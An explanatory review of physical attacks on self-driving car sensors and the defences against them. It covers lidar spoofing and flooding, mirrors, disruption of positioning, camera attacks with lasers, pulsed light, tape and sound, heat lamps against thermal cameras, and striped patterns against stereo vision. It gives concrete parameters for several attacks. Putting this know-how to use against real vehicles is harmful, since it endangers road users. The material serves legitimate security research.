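In earlier tests on moving targets, the vehicle travelled at no more than 5 km/h. Aiming is very difficult at higher speeds, because an error of one degree misses by about 1.7 metres at 100 metres. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues built a roadside device that finds a lidar by its infrared light and follows it automatically (*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, NDSS 2025).

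The attack was tested on a private road against a car with a lidar on its roof. The car made four runs at each speed, from 10 to 60 km/h, past a pedestrian who stood two metres from the lane. The attack began when the car was about 110 metres from the spoofing device.

They used ordinary flooding against the Horizon. For the Hesai AT128, which has pulse fingerprinting, they developed a faster version. If the lidar accepts a pulse gap that is wrong by up to Tα, and the attacker's pulses are TA apart, the chance that a false echo passes the check is ideally

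min(1, Tα/TA)

Pulses that are close enough together therefore always pass. Lasers overheat and lose power when fired this fast, so the attack uses the high rate only while the lidar is scanning the object to be hidden. In stationary tests, ordinary flooding removed at most about 20 per cent of the points from the AT128 and the XT32. The faster version removed 100 per cent of the AT128's points and 96 per cent of the XT32's, so the XT32's perfect result in the earlier simulation did not hold against a stronger attack.

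The next table shows how often the detector missed the pedestrian when the car drove at 60 km/h, compared with runs without an attack. Every miss during an attack counts as a success for the attack.

| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, attacked | Horizon, no attack | AT128, attacked | AT128, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
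| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 68% |

The result for the Horizon is strong, and higher speeds did not weaken the attack. If a car braked as in the earlier example but first detected the pedestrian at 20 metres, it would still be travelling at about 42 km/h when it reached them. The AT128 result is less clear, because although the attack plainly worked beyond 40 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian just as often without it between 20 and 30 metres. Sato and colleagues attribute the weaker results at short range mainly to their device sometimes failing to detect the lidar's pulses.

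They also attacked a small vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped seven metres before an inflatable car. Under flooding, it drove into the car at up to 5 km/h. In a separate test at up to 15 km/h, injected points formed a false wall, and the vehicle stopped in front of it until the attack ended. These tests show the whole path from a false reading to a wrong movement, but the vehicle was slow and used the older VLP-32c lidar.

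### Angles and distances that limit an attacker

The faster flooding attack works only over a narrow part of the lidar's view. Against the XT32, it removed 96 per cent of points when it covered 20 degrees, but only 38 per cent when it covered 60. A car 1.8 metres wide fills about 5 degrees of the view from 20 metres away and about 20 degrees from 5 metres, so the attacker must cover a much wider angle to hide a nearby car.

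Injection has a similar limit. Zhang and colleagues consider it difficult to make modern lidars and robust detectors report a false object less than about 5 metres away, where it would be most likely to cause hard braking. They think a moving false car at medium range is more practical. If the attacker can sustain this perception error over many scans, the vehicle's prediction software may predict that the false car will cross its path, causing the vehicle to brake.

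The road tests also assumed a straight, flat road and a lidar at a known height, and the device could follow only one lidar at a time. Sato and colleagues could not test the lidars in Waymo's robotaxis, which are not on sale, and none of the nine models they compared uses 1,550-nanometre light. Their study therefore provides little evidence about some of the lidars in commercial service.

### Mirrors

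A mirror needs neither a laser nor any aim at a moving target. Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, placed ordinary flat mirrors beside or in front of a car with an Ouster OS1-128 lidar. A mirror can send the lidar's pulses away so that no echo returns from the object behind it. It can also direct them onto another surface, whose echo comes back by the same route. The lidar assumes a straight path and reports

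d = (distance to the mirror) + (distance from the mirror to the surface)

If the mirror is 5 metres away and a wall is 3 metres from the mirror, the lidar reports a surface 8 metres away, behind the mirror. The size of the error depends on the surroundings, so no property of the lidar sets a useful γ. Randomizing the timing of pulses or fingerprinting them should not help, because the echo comes from the lidar's own pulse.

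In the removal test, a 60 by 40 centimetre mirror stood between the stationary car and a traffic cone 4 metres away. The cone vanished from the point cloud at all four mirror angles, and Autoware marked the cone's position as free space. This set-up is somewhat artificial, since a car driving forward would hit the mirror before the cone.

For the addition test, Yahia and colleagues put mirror tiles at the corner of a junction. With two tiles, Autoware reported an unknown object. With four, it reported a car with 65 per cent confidence, and with six the confidence rose to 74 per cent. When Autoware drove the test vehicle towards six tiles at 8 km/h, the vehicle stopped in every successful attack. The mirror's angle determined when the false car appeared. At 30 degrees, the false car appeared only a few metres away and caused an abrupt stop, while at 60 degrees the test vehicle stopped before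 the turn.

Yahia and colleagues suggest checking the scene with a thermal camera. In their images, the mirror looked cooler than the road, and no heat appeared where the lidar reported the false car. The first clue is weaker when everything is at a similar temperature. The second is ambiguous because a real obstacle, such as a cold concrete block, might show no heat either.

### False positions

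Many robots and some cars also use lidar to work out where they are. They match points in each new point cloud to nearby points in earlier clouds or a map, then look for the movement that best aligns the pairs. If false points distort this alignment, the vehicle misjudges its position, even when it detects every obstacle.

*SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports the first real attack of this kind on a robot travelling a long distance. The attack depended on finding places where the alignment was easy to disturb. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) extends the attack to places with many distinct features, such as city streets and rooms, where real points normally outweigh false ones.

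The attack injects a false flat wall or corner, so that the errors push the position estimate in a consistent direction, and moves it between scans. The software ignores the wall if it moves farther between scans than the maximum distance for pairing points, so the most harmful movement should be just below that limit. Simulations confirmed this. With a limit of 1 metre, the position error was largest when the wall moved at 9.8 metres per second, or 0.98 metres per scan at ten scans a second. With a limit of half a metre, the most harmful speed was half as high.

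Nagata and colleagues simulated attacks from 100 places along each of three routes and counted an attack as successful if it caused a position error of at least 3 metres. A stationary false wall succeeded in 22.8 per cent of cases, and the new attack in 87.2 per cent. In real indoor tests with a VLP-16 lidar, the success rate was nearly 100 per cent for all three positioning programs. However, they processed each recording 100 times with different random settings, so the 100 runs were not separate physical attacks.

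Such errors are far larger than any workable γ for a car that must keep to its lane. Nagata and colleagues cite earlier estimates that an error of 0.29 metres on an ordinary road, or 0.74 metres on a motorway, may be enough to leave the lane. Their threshold for a successful attack is about ten times the smaller figure.

ISD-SLAM, a defence against lidar spoofing, compares the speed and direction from the lidar with those from inertial sensors, which measure the vehicle's motion without sensing its surroundings. If the measurements differ too much, the vehicle ignores the lidar and estimates its position from the inertial sensors. It restarts lidar positioning when the attack ends. In simulation, 96 per cent of the alarms were correct, and the system detected 97 per cent of the spoofing errors.

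The defence replaces lidar error with inertial error, which a laser cannot change. But inertial estimates drift, so the error bound has to grow with time, and a proof would have to limit how long the vehicle may continue without its lidar. The detector also needs tuning in advance, which Nagata and colleagues find difficult for an unknown route. They expect lidars with random timing or fingerprints to resist the attack, since it requires a known scan pattern.

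### Recovering the true echoes

Flooding does not stop the real echoes from reaching the lidar. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (Yoshida, Sato et al., 2026) uses these echoes to rebuild the scene. A lidar normally records how the light varies after each pulse, picks out a peak and discards the rest. Under attack, that peak usually comes from the attacker, but the full recording still contains the weaker true echo.

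Many modern lidars take several measurements at once. The attacker's beam is wide enough to reach all the receivers, so the same false pulses appear in every recording, while the true echoes differ because each of the lidar's beams meets a different surface. The defence, a neural network called PULSAR-Net, marks the false pulses. The lidar then removes them and takes the strongest remaining peak.

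In simulated attacks with five measurements at once, PULSAR-Net placed 86 to 90 per cent of the points within half a metre of their true distance, compared with about 3 per cent without it. Subtracting the average of the recordings recovered at most 38 per cent, because it left some false pulses in place and weakened the real ones.

Yoshida and colleagues then attacked a lidar that they had developed with a manufacturer to output the full recordings. PULSAR-Net, which they had trained only on synthetic data, recovered 92 per cent of the hidden vehicles in stationary scenes and 73 per cent in driving tests at up to 30.5 km/h. In the stationary scenes, the best detector scored 67.1 out of 100 without an attack, zero under attack and 69.4 after reconstruction.

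Any reconstruction makes flooding less effective, but about one hidden vehicle in four still goes undetected in the driving result. The half-metre figure does not limit the error in the other 10 to 14 per cent of points, so it is not a γ of half a metre. The method also needs recordings that most lidars discard, so a software update alone could not add it to existing vehicles.

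## Attacks on cameras with light, sound and repeated patterns

Before a network receives an image, a lens focuses light from the scene, a sensor records it, often one row at a time, and a processor corrects the result and may merge several exposures. Vehicles with two cameras then compare their images to calculate distance. An attacker can interfere at any of these stages. Some attacks cause a distance error in metres, which engineers can compare with γ, while others make an object disappear or appear.

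### Light on objects, signs and traffic lights

A projector can do much the same as a printed patch, but the attacker can switch it off afterwards. *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation* (Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues, 2025) describes projecting a pattern onto an object to disturb a network that estimates distance from a single camera. "Physics in the loop" means that the search for a harmful pattern uses the real projector and camera, so it doesn't need a model of how the object's surface changes the colours. The attack causes a continuous error, a wrong distance to an object that is still visible to the camera.

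Shining light on a traffic sign can make a perception system misclassify it. Laskov (2026), in *Fooling and blinding self-driving cars in different ways*, highlights an example from Gupta and Passerone's survey in which a flashlight makes the system read a 30 km/h sign as an 80 km/h sign.

Projection is mainly a threat at night or in deep shade, because direct sunlight is much brighter than projected light. A projector that puts 3,000 lumens on one square metre adds 3,000 lux. That is about 3 per cent of direct sunlight, which is roughly 100,000 lux, but a hundred times the light from a 30-lux street lamp.

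Kühr and colleagues describe infrared attacks on sign classifiers. The attacks work because silicon camera sensors record near-infrared light unless a filter blocks it, so a sign can look normal to a driver but have bright areas in the camera's image. A good infrared filter should remove most of the effect, although some cameras lack one because the extra light helps at night.

*On the Vulnerability of Traffic Light Recognition Systems to Laser Illumination Attacks* (2024) describes how mirrors inside a traffic light's housing scatter a laser beam, so that the signal looks genuinely lit to a camera. In *Rolling Colors*, Yan, Xu and colleagues also use a laser against traffic light recognition, and they note that a narrow beam travels far and is hard to spot. If a car reads a red light as green, the error is total, as it is with a misread sign. In *Blinded by the beam*, Solanki, Amiri and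 colleagues (2026) report a fixed laser pattern that disrupts object detection without the constant adjustment that earlier laser attacks on cameras needed.

### Tape and film on the lens

An attacker who can touch a parked car can interfere with its camera without a light source by putting tape or film on the lens. Tape is too close to the lens to be in focus, so it doesn't appear as a shape in the image. Translucent tape scatters light and blurs everything behind it, and opaque tape darkens the image or blocks it completely. A transparent film can be harder to notice because it may have no visible effect until a bright light, such as another vehicle's headlight, comes into view. The film may then stretch that light into a streak that follows the vehicle from image to image.

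Opaque tape on a lidar's cover blocks both the outgoing pulses and their echoes. The lidar then produces no points in those directions, much as it does for open sky. This hiding attack travels with the car, unlike a roadside laser, and lasts until someone removes the tape.

### Sound and image stabilization

Some cameras correct for shaking by measuring their rotation with a gyroscope, then moving the lens with a motor or shifting the image in software. The gyroscope contains a tiny vibrating mass, and sound at the right frequency can disturb this mass so that the gyroscope registers a rotation that never happened. The stabilizer then moves the lens to correct for this false rotation, which blurs a steady image.

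The amount of blur depends on how long the sensor collects light. For small angles, it is roughly

blur in pixels = f × (false rotation rate) × (exposure time)

where f is the focal length of the lens expressed in pixels. With f = 1,000, a false rotation of 0.5 radians (29 degrees) per second and an exposure of 10 milliseconds, the blur is 5 pixels. A pedestrian half a metre wide and 40 metres away is only about 12 pixels wide in such an image, so a detector could miss them. In bright sunlight, the exposure might last one millisecond, and the blur would be a harmless half pixel.

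Blur can cause a total error by hiding an object. Stabilization software that shifts the whole image causes a continuous error. For example, a shift of 10 pixels makes an object 20 metres away appear 0.2 metres to the side of its true position. A camera without stabilization is immune to both.

### Stripes from a rolling shutter

Most inexpensive cameras have a rolling shutter and record an image row by row. If a camera has 1,000 rows and starts a new one every 20 microseconds, the last row starts about 20 milliseconds after the first. A lamp that flickers 1,000 times a second looks steady to a person, but it goes through 20 cycles in that time, so the image contains 20 bright and 20 dark stripes, each about 25 rows high.

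Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible Perturbations*, lit objects with LEDs designed to flicker in a way that produced a particular pattern of stripes. A general image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, gave the label they wanted in up to 84 per cent of cases. The tests involved no roads or vehicles.

Exposure time limits this attack too. Each row collects light throughout its exposure, so if the exposure covers several complete flicker cycles, every row receives about the same amount and the stripes fade. A camera that needs 10 milliseconds per row at night would average out ten cycles of the lamp in this example. An attacker could slow the flicker down, but people would begin to notice it. In daylight the exposure is short enough for stripes to appear, but the sun outshines the lamp.

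### Pulsed light and merged exposures

A street at night contains both headlights and dark corners, and no single exposure shows both well. Many cameras therefore take several exposures of different lengths and merge them into one image, which is called high dynamic range (HDR) imaging. This technique works only if the lighting stays the same across the exposures.

Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, violate this assumption with a pulsed lamp. One commercial sensor they cite uses exposures of about 0.8, 6.25 and 50 milliseconds. If a lamp flashed very briefly every 10 milliseconds, the longest exposure would catch five flashes, while the shortest would usually catch none. The merging software would then receive a long exposure inconsistent with the short one. Makers keep this software secret, but it could plausibly discard the overexposed image and rely on the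 short exposure, which is almost black at night, so the extra light would make the final image darker.

This did happen with some cameras. Domeke and colleagues placed seven cameras indoors in low light, two metres from a 2-watt lamp. They compared the attack with continuous light of the same measured brightness and with flashes at random frequencies, to separate the effect of timing from the effect of glare.

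| Camera | Frames at least 80% darker than with continuous light | Than with random flashes |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 50.0% | 24.9% |
| Wyze Battery Cam Pro | 33.7% | 33.5% |
| Raspberry Pi Module 3 | 0% | 8.0% |
| Raspberry Pi HQ (no HDR) | 1.0% | 6.3% |
| Three others | 0% | 0% |

The Wyze, a home security camera, gives the clearest evidence. Its median brightness was 11.2 without the lamp, 68.2 with continuous light and 81.5 with random flashes, but only 9.0 under attack. In all ten attack trials it also switched on its spotlight or infrared mode, as if the room had gone dark, and it never did so in the 20 control trials. The Raspberry Pi HQ doesn't merge exposures, yet it lost at least half its brightness in more than a quarter of frames, so strong flashes evidently disturb other parts of a camera as well.

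The attack weakens with distance and ambient light. On the iPhone, the median change in brightness at eight metres was about a fifth of the change at two metres. The median change was also about a tenth as large in dim room light (27 lux) as in darkness. In simulated daylight, the change stayed below about 8 per cent even at the closest settings.

The only test with a car used a comma 3X, a camera unit that runs the open-source driver-assistance system OpenPilot. The car was parked outdoors with the lamp three metres straight ahead. The area around a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness in 23 per cent of frames, and in the worst frame its contrast with the background fell by 90.8 per cent. A speed limit sign and a pedestrian became brighter, and the pedestrian's measured contrast increased, although glare and a dark band covered part of the road.

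OpenPilot normally displayed a green path on an open road and a red one when an object was in the way, but under attack it displayed neither. Domeke and colleagues could see only the display, so they do not interpret this as a failure of detection or planning. If the cone did vanish from the car's estimate, the error would be total. The test did not produce a distance error in metres, so it provides little information about γ.

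They also tried a defence that drops an exposure if its brightness doesn't fit the others. It found the corrupted exposure in all 756 simulated night scenes and cut the median brightness error from 60 to 13 per cent. The simulated attack always affected only the longest exposure, which a real attacker could not guarantee but would not need to. The attack does not cover cameras that capture bright and dark detail simultaneously.

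### Heat lamps and thermal cameras

Thermal cameras record infrared radiation from warm objects, at wavelengths of 8 to 14 micrometres. They work in darkness and fog, and several self-driving companies, including Zoox, have added them to their vehicles. In *The Heat is On*, Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues (2026) found three weaknesses in how these cameras process images and exploited all three with an inexpensive ceramic heat lamp for reptiles. The lamp reaches 240 °C and gives off no visible light.

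The first weakness is in the adjustment of contrast. A thermal sensor distinguishes many thousands of levels, which the camera has to compress into 256. In scenes with a wide spread of temperatures, a common method of doing this becomes a simple linear scale:

brightness = α × 255 × (I − Iₘᵢₙ) / (Iₘₐₓ − Iₘᵢₙ)

Here I is the raw value of a pixel, Iₘᵢₙ and Iₘₐₓ are the lowest and highest values in the image, and α is a constant of the camera. Suppose raw values are proportional to temperature, α is 1 and the scene ranges from 10 to 40 °C. A pedestrian at 30 °C then has a brightness of 255 × 20/30 = 170. If a lamp at 240 °C comes into view, the pedestrian's brightness falls to 255 × 20/230, or about 22, and the pedestrian almost merges with the background. The lamp can be anywhere in the image, because it changes the scale for every pixel.

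In a laboratory test, the lamp reduced the pedestrian's brightness by 91 per cent from two metres away from the camera and by 50 per cent from 20 metres. Brightness varies continuously, but once it is low enough the detector misses the pedestrian, and the vehicle's estimate omits them entirely.

The second weakness comes from calibration. Thermal sensors drift as they warm up, so every few minutes the camera estimates a correction for each pixel and subtracts it from later images. If a lamp is in view during calibration, the correction includes some of the lamp's heat. The camera keeps subtracting that heat after the lamp is gone, which leaves a dark mark in the lamp's shape. Bhupathiraju and colleagues gave the lamp a human outline, and detectors reported a pedestrian.

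They tested both attacks on a car at 40 km/h, with three cameras and three detectors. In the hiding test, the pedestrian stood next to the lamp and the car approached from 50 metres away. In the other test, the car drove 500 metres after the camera had been near the lamp.

| Camera | Real pedestrian missed | False pedestrian detected |
|---|---|---|
| FLIR Boson | 100% | at least 55.1% |
| InfiRay T2S | 93–100% | at least 91.8% |
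| FPV XK-C130 | 43–78% | at least 83.6% |

These are among the strongest results for any camera attack on a moving vehicle. With stationary cameras and no lamp, the detectors found the pedestrian at least 96 per cent of the time. However, for the stationary tests, Bhupathiraju and colleagues set the Boson to use the linear scale, to imitate a scene with widely varying temperatures. In a large set of thermal driving images, 19 to 32 per cent met that condition at two typical camera settings, so the attack would not work everywhere.

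In a closed loop, the calibration attack doesn't require the attacker to maintain a false reading while the car is moving, as the braking example did for 0.75 seconds, because the camera maintains it. Driving 500 metres at 40 km/h takes 45 seconds, and the mark can last until the next calibration. The difficult part is the setup, because the lamp has to be half a metre from the camera, or three metres for the Boson, for between 5 and 83 seconds. Bhupathiraju and colleagues suggest doing this in a queue at a traffic light, with the lamp at the roadside or in the car in front.

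The third weakness is in the lens, where part of the lamp's radiation reflects between the surfaces and forms a second image on the opposite side of the picture's centre. In an ordinary camera this "ghost" usually has the shape of the aperture, but in a thermal camera it keeps the shape of the source. At night, with a stationary camera one to two metres from the lamp, detectors reported a ghost pedestrian in 61 to 100 per cent of images. With the camera on a ground robot moving at 2.5 km/h, the three detectors reported one in 76, 28 and 24 per cent of images.

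Pairing the thermal camera with an ordinary one helped only partly. Bhupathiraju and colleagues added the false pedestrians to recorded thermal images and left the matching visible-light images unchanged. Two networks that combine both kinds of image still detected the calibration marks as pedestrians in up to 56 and 70 per cent of cases, and the ghosts in more than 90 per cent.

### How two cameras measure distance

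Stereo vision gets distance from two cameras mounted side by side. The closer an object is, the more its position differs between the two images. Let B be the distance between the cameras, called the baseline, and let f again be the focal length in pixels. A point lies Z metres ahead and x metres to the right of the left camera. By similar triangles, it appears fx/Z pixels from the centre of the left image and f(x − B)/Z pixels from the centre of the right one. The difference between these positions is the disparity d:

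d = fx/Z − f(x − B)/Z = fB/Z

Solving for the distance gives

Z = fB/d

With f = 1,000 pixels and B = 0.5 metres, a disparity of 25 pixels means a distance of 500/25 = 20 metres. An ordinary error of one pixel changes this to 20.8 metres. At 40 metres the disparity is 12.5 pixels, and the same error adds 3.5 metres. Any γ for stereo vision therefore has to grow roughly with the square of the distance.

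To find d, the software takes a small area of the left image and looks along the same row of the right image for the area that resembles it most. *DepthVanish* (2025) writes the mismatch as a cost C(x, d) for pixel x and disparity d, and the software picks the d with the lowest cost. If the surface has a pattern that repeats every s pixels, then

C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns) for every whole number n

A stripe looks just like the next stripe, so several disparities fit about equally well. With s = 10 pixels and a wall 20 metres away, the candidates are:

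| Stripe matched | Disparity | Reported distance |
|---|---|---|
| Two places off | 5 pixels | 100 m |
| One place off | 15 pixels | 33.3 m |
| Correct | 25 pixels | 20 m |
| One place off, other direction | 35 pixels | 14.3 m |
| Two places off, other direction | 45 pixels | 11.1 m |

The errors are lopsided. One stripe off in one direction adds 13.3 metres, and in the other it takes away only 5.7.

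What happens as the car approaches depends on the real spacing of the stripes, w. At distance Z, the stripes are fw/Z pixels apart in the image. A match that is n stripes off therefore gives

reported distance = fB / (fB/Z − nfw/Z) = Z × B/(B − nw)

Stripes 0.2 metres apart appear ten pixels apart at 20 metres, and for n = 1 the factor is 0.5/0.3, or 1.67. This factor is the same at every distance, so as long as the software keeps selecting the neighbouring stripe, the car overestimates its distance to the wall by two-thirds. In the earlier braking example, the car would hit the wall at about 50 km/h.

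As nw approaches B, the reported distance grows without limit. If the stripes are 0.25 metres apart and the match is two stripes off, the disparity is zero and the reported distance is infinite. This turns a continuous error into a total one, and the geometry of the cameras sets no finite γ. An engineer could still get a finite γ through the software, for instance by making it reject any surface with several equally good matches, but the car would then have no distance for that surface.

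### Stripes that work and stripes that don't

A repeated pattern doesn't always cause such an error. In one test from *DepthVanish*, the software measured the distance to a plain repeating patch as 7.1 metres when it was seven metres away. The edges of the patch probably help the software, since only the correct disparity lines up both the edges and the stripes, and many programs extend a high-confidence match to neighbouring pixels. Adding regular gaps between the repeats made the patches far more effective, including against a commercial depth camera.

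*Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) also identified repeated blocks as a feature of effective patches, along with dense hollow shapes and sharp edges. Its physical test used a ground robot with cameras 0.3 metres apart and 1.8 metres above the ground, about as high as they would be on an SUV. The robot drove towards two patches and stopped two metres away. It had no lidar to measure the true distances, so the researchers estimated them by stereo matching on surfaces with distinctive colours. These estimates are less certain than the distances measured in the lidar tests.

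*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), a University of Florida announcement from September, describes a broader study led by Sara Rampazzi with two universities in Japan, for the ACM CCS security conference that November. The team tested several sensors, conventional matching programs and neural networks, and found the same weakness in all of them. In a driving test, they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car. The perception system of the vehicle behind placed part of the car closer than it was, by enough to trigger a response such as braking. According to the announcement, a pattern can also make an obstacle seem farther away, which is more dangerous for the vehicle itself by the calculation above. The announcement gives no distances, speeds or success rates.

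Rampazzi stresses that "these things can also happen naturally", for example at a striped fence. Unlike an optimized patch, such a fence may well turn up during test drives in ordinary traffic, so the largest errors recorded when measuring γ may already include a few wrong matches. The drives would still underestimate the error an attack can cause, because an attacker can put a pattern on the back of a vehicle and choose the spacing that does the most harm for a given baseline. To prevent wrong matches, one of the Florida team's defences changes conventional software so that it recognizes repetition, and another modifies the neural networks.

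Two lamps can have the same effect as two stripes. *DoubleStar* (2021) placed two lamps nine metres from a stereo camera, and the software paired one lamp in the left image with the other lamp in the right image. The formula for stripes also applies to lamps, with w as the sideways distance between them. If the two lamps were half a metre apart, and the two cameras were also half a metre apart, the software would report an obstacle at 9 × 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5) = 4.5 metres, where there is nothing. The opposite pairing makes the light seem farther away than it is.

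Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2026), in *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-Scale*, come closest to causing a total error. They cover a whole vehicle in a camouflage texture that makes its estimated stereo distance blend into the background's from a range of viewpoints. When they tested the camouflage on a full perception system, the system missed obstacles and planned faulty paths. The evidence comes from simulation and real stereo images, so we don't know whether a car following those paths would have hit anything.

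## Whether a false reading reaches the vehicle's motion

Many of the attack tests described so far stopped at a detector's output or a car's display. In a conventional self-driving car, the detector's output goes through several more steps before it affects the brakes, and each step can weaken a false reading or make it worse. Sensor fusion combines several sensors into one estimate, tracking follows each object over time, prediction estimates where the object will go, and planning chooses a path and a speed.

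### From one sensor to the brakes

Suppose a camera and a lidar both measure the distance to the car ahead. A common way to fuse the two readings is a weighted average that gives more weight to the sensor with the smaller ordinary errors:

fused distance = (σ₂²·z₁ + σ₁²·z₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

Here z₁ and σ₁ are the camera's reading and typical error, and z₂ and σ₂ are the lidar's. If the typical errors are 2 metres for the camera and 0.1 metres for the lidar, an attack that adds 15 metres to the camera's reading moves the fused distance by only 4 centimetres. The same attack on the lidar moves it by 14.96 metres. This kind of fusion therefore protects well against an attack on the sensor with the larger typical error, but hardly at all against an attack on the other sensor. The weights are also calculated from ordinary errors, so they have the same weakness as a γ measured in ordinary traffic.

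Averaging cannot help when one sensor misses the object, so the designer needs a rule for disagreements. If the car accepts any object that either sensor detects, a hiding attack has to defeat both sensors, but an appearing attack has to defeat only one. If the car requires both sensors to agree, hiding becomes the easier attack.

Tracking mainly protects against short errors. Suppose a tracker deletes an object only after a full second without a detection. In the braking example, the car covers 20 metres in that second, so a hiding attack has to begin at least 20 metres before the point where the car should brake. At ten images a second, it also has to cause ten misses in a row. If the attack hides the object in 90 per cent of images, independently, the probability of ten misses in ten images is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent, and every detection restarts the clock. (The commercial cars that remember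 road signs until they have passed them are an extreme case of the same protection.)

### What an attack has to achieve

Zhang and colleagues reviewed 121 papers and drew graphs of how attacks lead from a sensor error to a physical effect such as hard braking or a collision. Every link in a graph has a condition, and three properties of the error recur: how precisely the attacker can control it, how continuously it lasts from frame to frame, and how close to the vehicle it occurs.

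Weather, light and the attacker's limited knowledge make attacks less precise. Some published attacks also rely on information that a distant attacker would probably not have, such as one that uses the victim's own lidar data to optimize false satellite navigation signals.

An attack's continuity across frames matters because trackers and filters correct brief faults. In an experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite, sustaining an error in a predicted path over six frames was much harder than causing it in one. They rate an attack's continuity as at most medium if it succeeds in fewer than 90 per cent of frames.

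A vehicle is more likely to brake hard for a close object, but close objects are also harder to fake or hide, with both camera attacks and lidar spoofing. One attack used everyday objects to hide a target from a lidar at distances down to five metres, but it worked less well as the target came closer.

Sensor fusion is another obstacle, but researchers tested only 4 of the 59 attacks on object detection or localization in the review against it.

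Many test systems are also simpler than real driving software. Earlier attacks targeted a neural predictor that Apollo uses only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Otherwise, Apollo bases its predictions mostly on lane information. Apollo also smooths the recorded motion of objects and may make no prediction for one that is hardly moving. One published attack relied on false motion predictions for a parked car, which Apollo would not have made.

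Some errors are harmful only in particular scenes. A misread sign, a delayed detection or a wrong prediction affects planning indirectly, so the attacker has to find or create a situation where the error causes harm. For example, a missed stop sign at an empty junction leads to a traffic violation but no crash.

The review also found that tracking and prediction can turn a distant false object into a predicted collision, as with the spoofed car at medium range. Finally, it found that errors in the vehicle's estimate of its own position spread to detection, prediction and planning, which all use that estimate.

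Zhang and colleagues tried three such routes on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives:

- They switched the label of a nearby car to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker dropped the car's history, and the new track was too short for a prediction, so the car had no predicted path.
- They delayed the lidar data by one second. A detector that fuses camera and lidar then missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead.
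- They shifted the vehicle's estimated position by less than a metre. The predictor then expected another vehicle to accelerate towards it.

These errors were inserted in software, so the experiments show that the links exist, but not that an attacker could trigger them on a road.

The graphs rest on expert judgement. Two experts drew each one, and 15 security researchers then checked examples based on papers they had written or knew well. At least 90 per cent rated the graphs correct or largely correct on each of six measures, but only 53 per cent approved of how the graphs handle uncertainty. The review is a good guide to what can stop an attack, but it doesn't give the probability that an attack will be stopped.

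### Redundancy and independence

The usual argument for a second sensor is that both are unlikely to fail at once. The probability is

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A fails)

If the failures are independent, the second factor is P(B fails). Two sensors that each miss an object once in 1,000 times would then both miss it once in 1,000,000 times. If B fails in half the cases where A does, both miss it once in 2,000 times.

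*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) relies on this argument. It proposes that at least two independent subsystems should be able to detect every object, and states that this makes each subsystem easier to validate. Independence could greatly reduce the testing needed. If the target is at most one joint failure in a billion hours, testing the whole system would take three billion hours without a failure, by the 3/N rule. If the subsystems are independent, each may fail once in about 31,600 hours, because 31,600² is about a billion. Showing that takes about 95,000 hours without a failure for each subsystem.

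Road tests would take too long to establish that A and B fail independently. To show that B fails on at most one in 31,600 of the occasions when A fails, engineers would have to observe about 95,000 failures of A. If A fails once every 31,600 hours, that would take three billion hours, as long as testing the whole system. Engineers therefore need other evidence of independence, such as that darkness impairs a camera but not a lidar.

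*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) requires engineers to analyze whether sensor errors are independent before they relax the test targets for each sensor. It considers a binomial model, which assumes independence, and a beta-binomial model, which allows for dependence, in effect by letting the failure rate vary between situations.

Suppose 1 per cent of drives take place in fog, and that each of two sensors fails on 10 per cent of those drives and never on others. Each sensor then fails on one drive in a thousand, so a calculation that assumes independence predicts one joint failure in a million drives. But even if the sensors fail independently within the fog, both fail on 1 per cent of foggy drives, which is one drive in 10,000 overall, a hundred times the predicted rate.

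An attacker can create a shared condition that is far worse than fog. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, point out that fusion is more robust only if nobody attacks all the sensors at once. They designed a single object to escape detection by both camera and LiDAR. An object's shape affects both where it reflects laser pulses and how it looks in an image, so a search over shapes can find one that misleads both sensors.

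The search was difficult because the attackers could not directly calculate how a small change in shape would affect the detectors' output. Some of the steps from shape to sensor data, and from lidar points to the features the network uses, are not differentiable. Cao and colleagues developed a method to get around this, then 3D-printed the object and recorded it with a real camera and lidar. They report that the attack also works from different vehicle positions and transfers to other fusion algorithms.

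When such an object is in the road, P(A fails) and P(B fails, given that A fails) are both high, even if each sensor rarely fails in ordinary traffic. The physical difference between a camera and a lidar gives little protection here, although it is the best reason to expect independent failures in darkness.

An attacker can sometimes succeed by deceiving only one sensor. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack that changes only the lidar data, in a region chosen so that the lidar dominates the fused result. The weighted average above has the same weakness.

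### Small errors that make a planner fail

Engineers often judge a perception module by an average score over many scenes. Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, looked for errors that barely lower this score but still make the car break a driving rule, such as the rule against collisions. Let y be the true scene over time, ŷ the perceived scene and m the perception score, where 1 is perfect. Let r be a number that falls below zero when the car breaks the rule. The aim is to find

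the largest m(ŷ, y) for which r < 0

The search has two stages. The first removes one vehicle from the perceived scene for a whole run. If this causes a crash, the search shortens the disappearance by repeated halving to find roughly the shortest one that still causes a crash. The second stage restores missing detections at random, with small errors in position and direction, and keeps a change if the score rises and the car still crashes.

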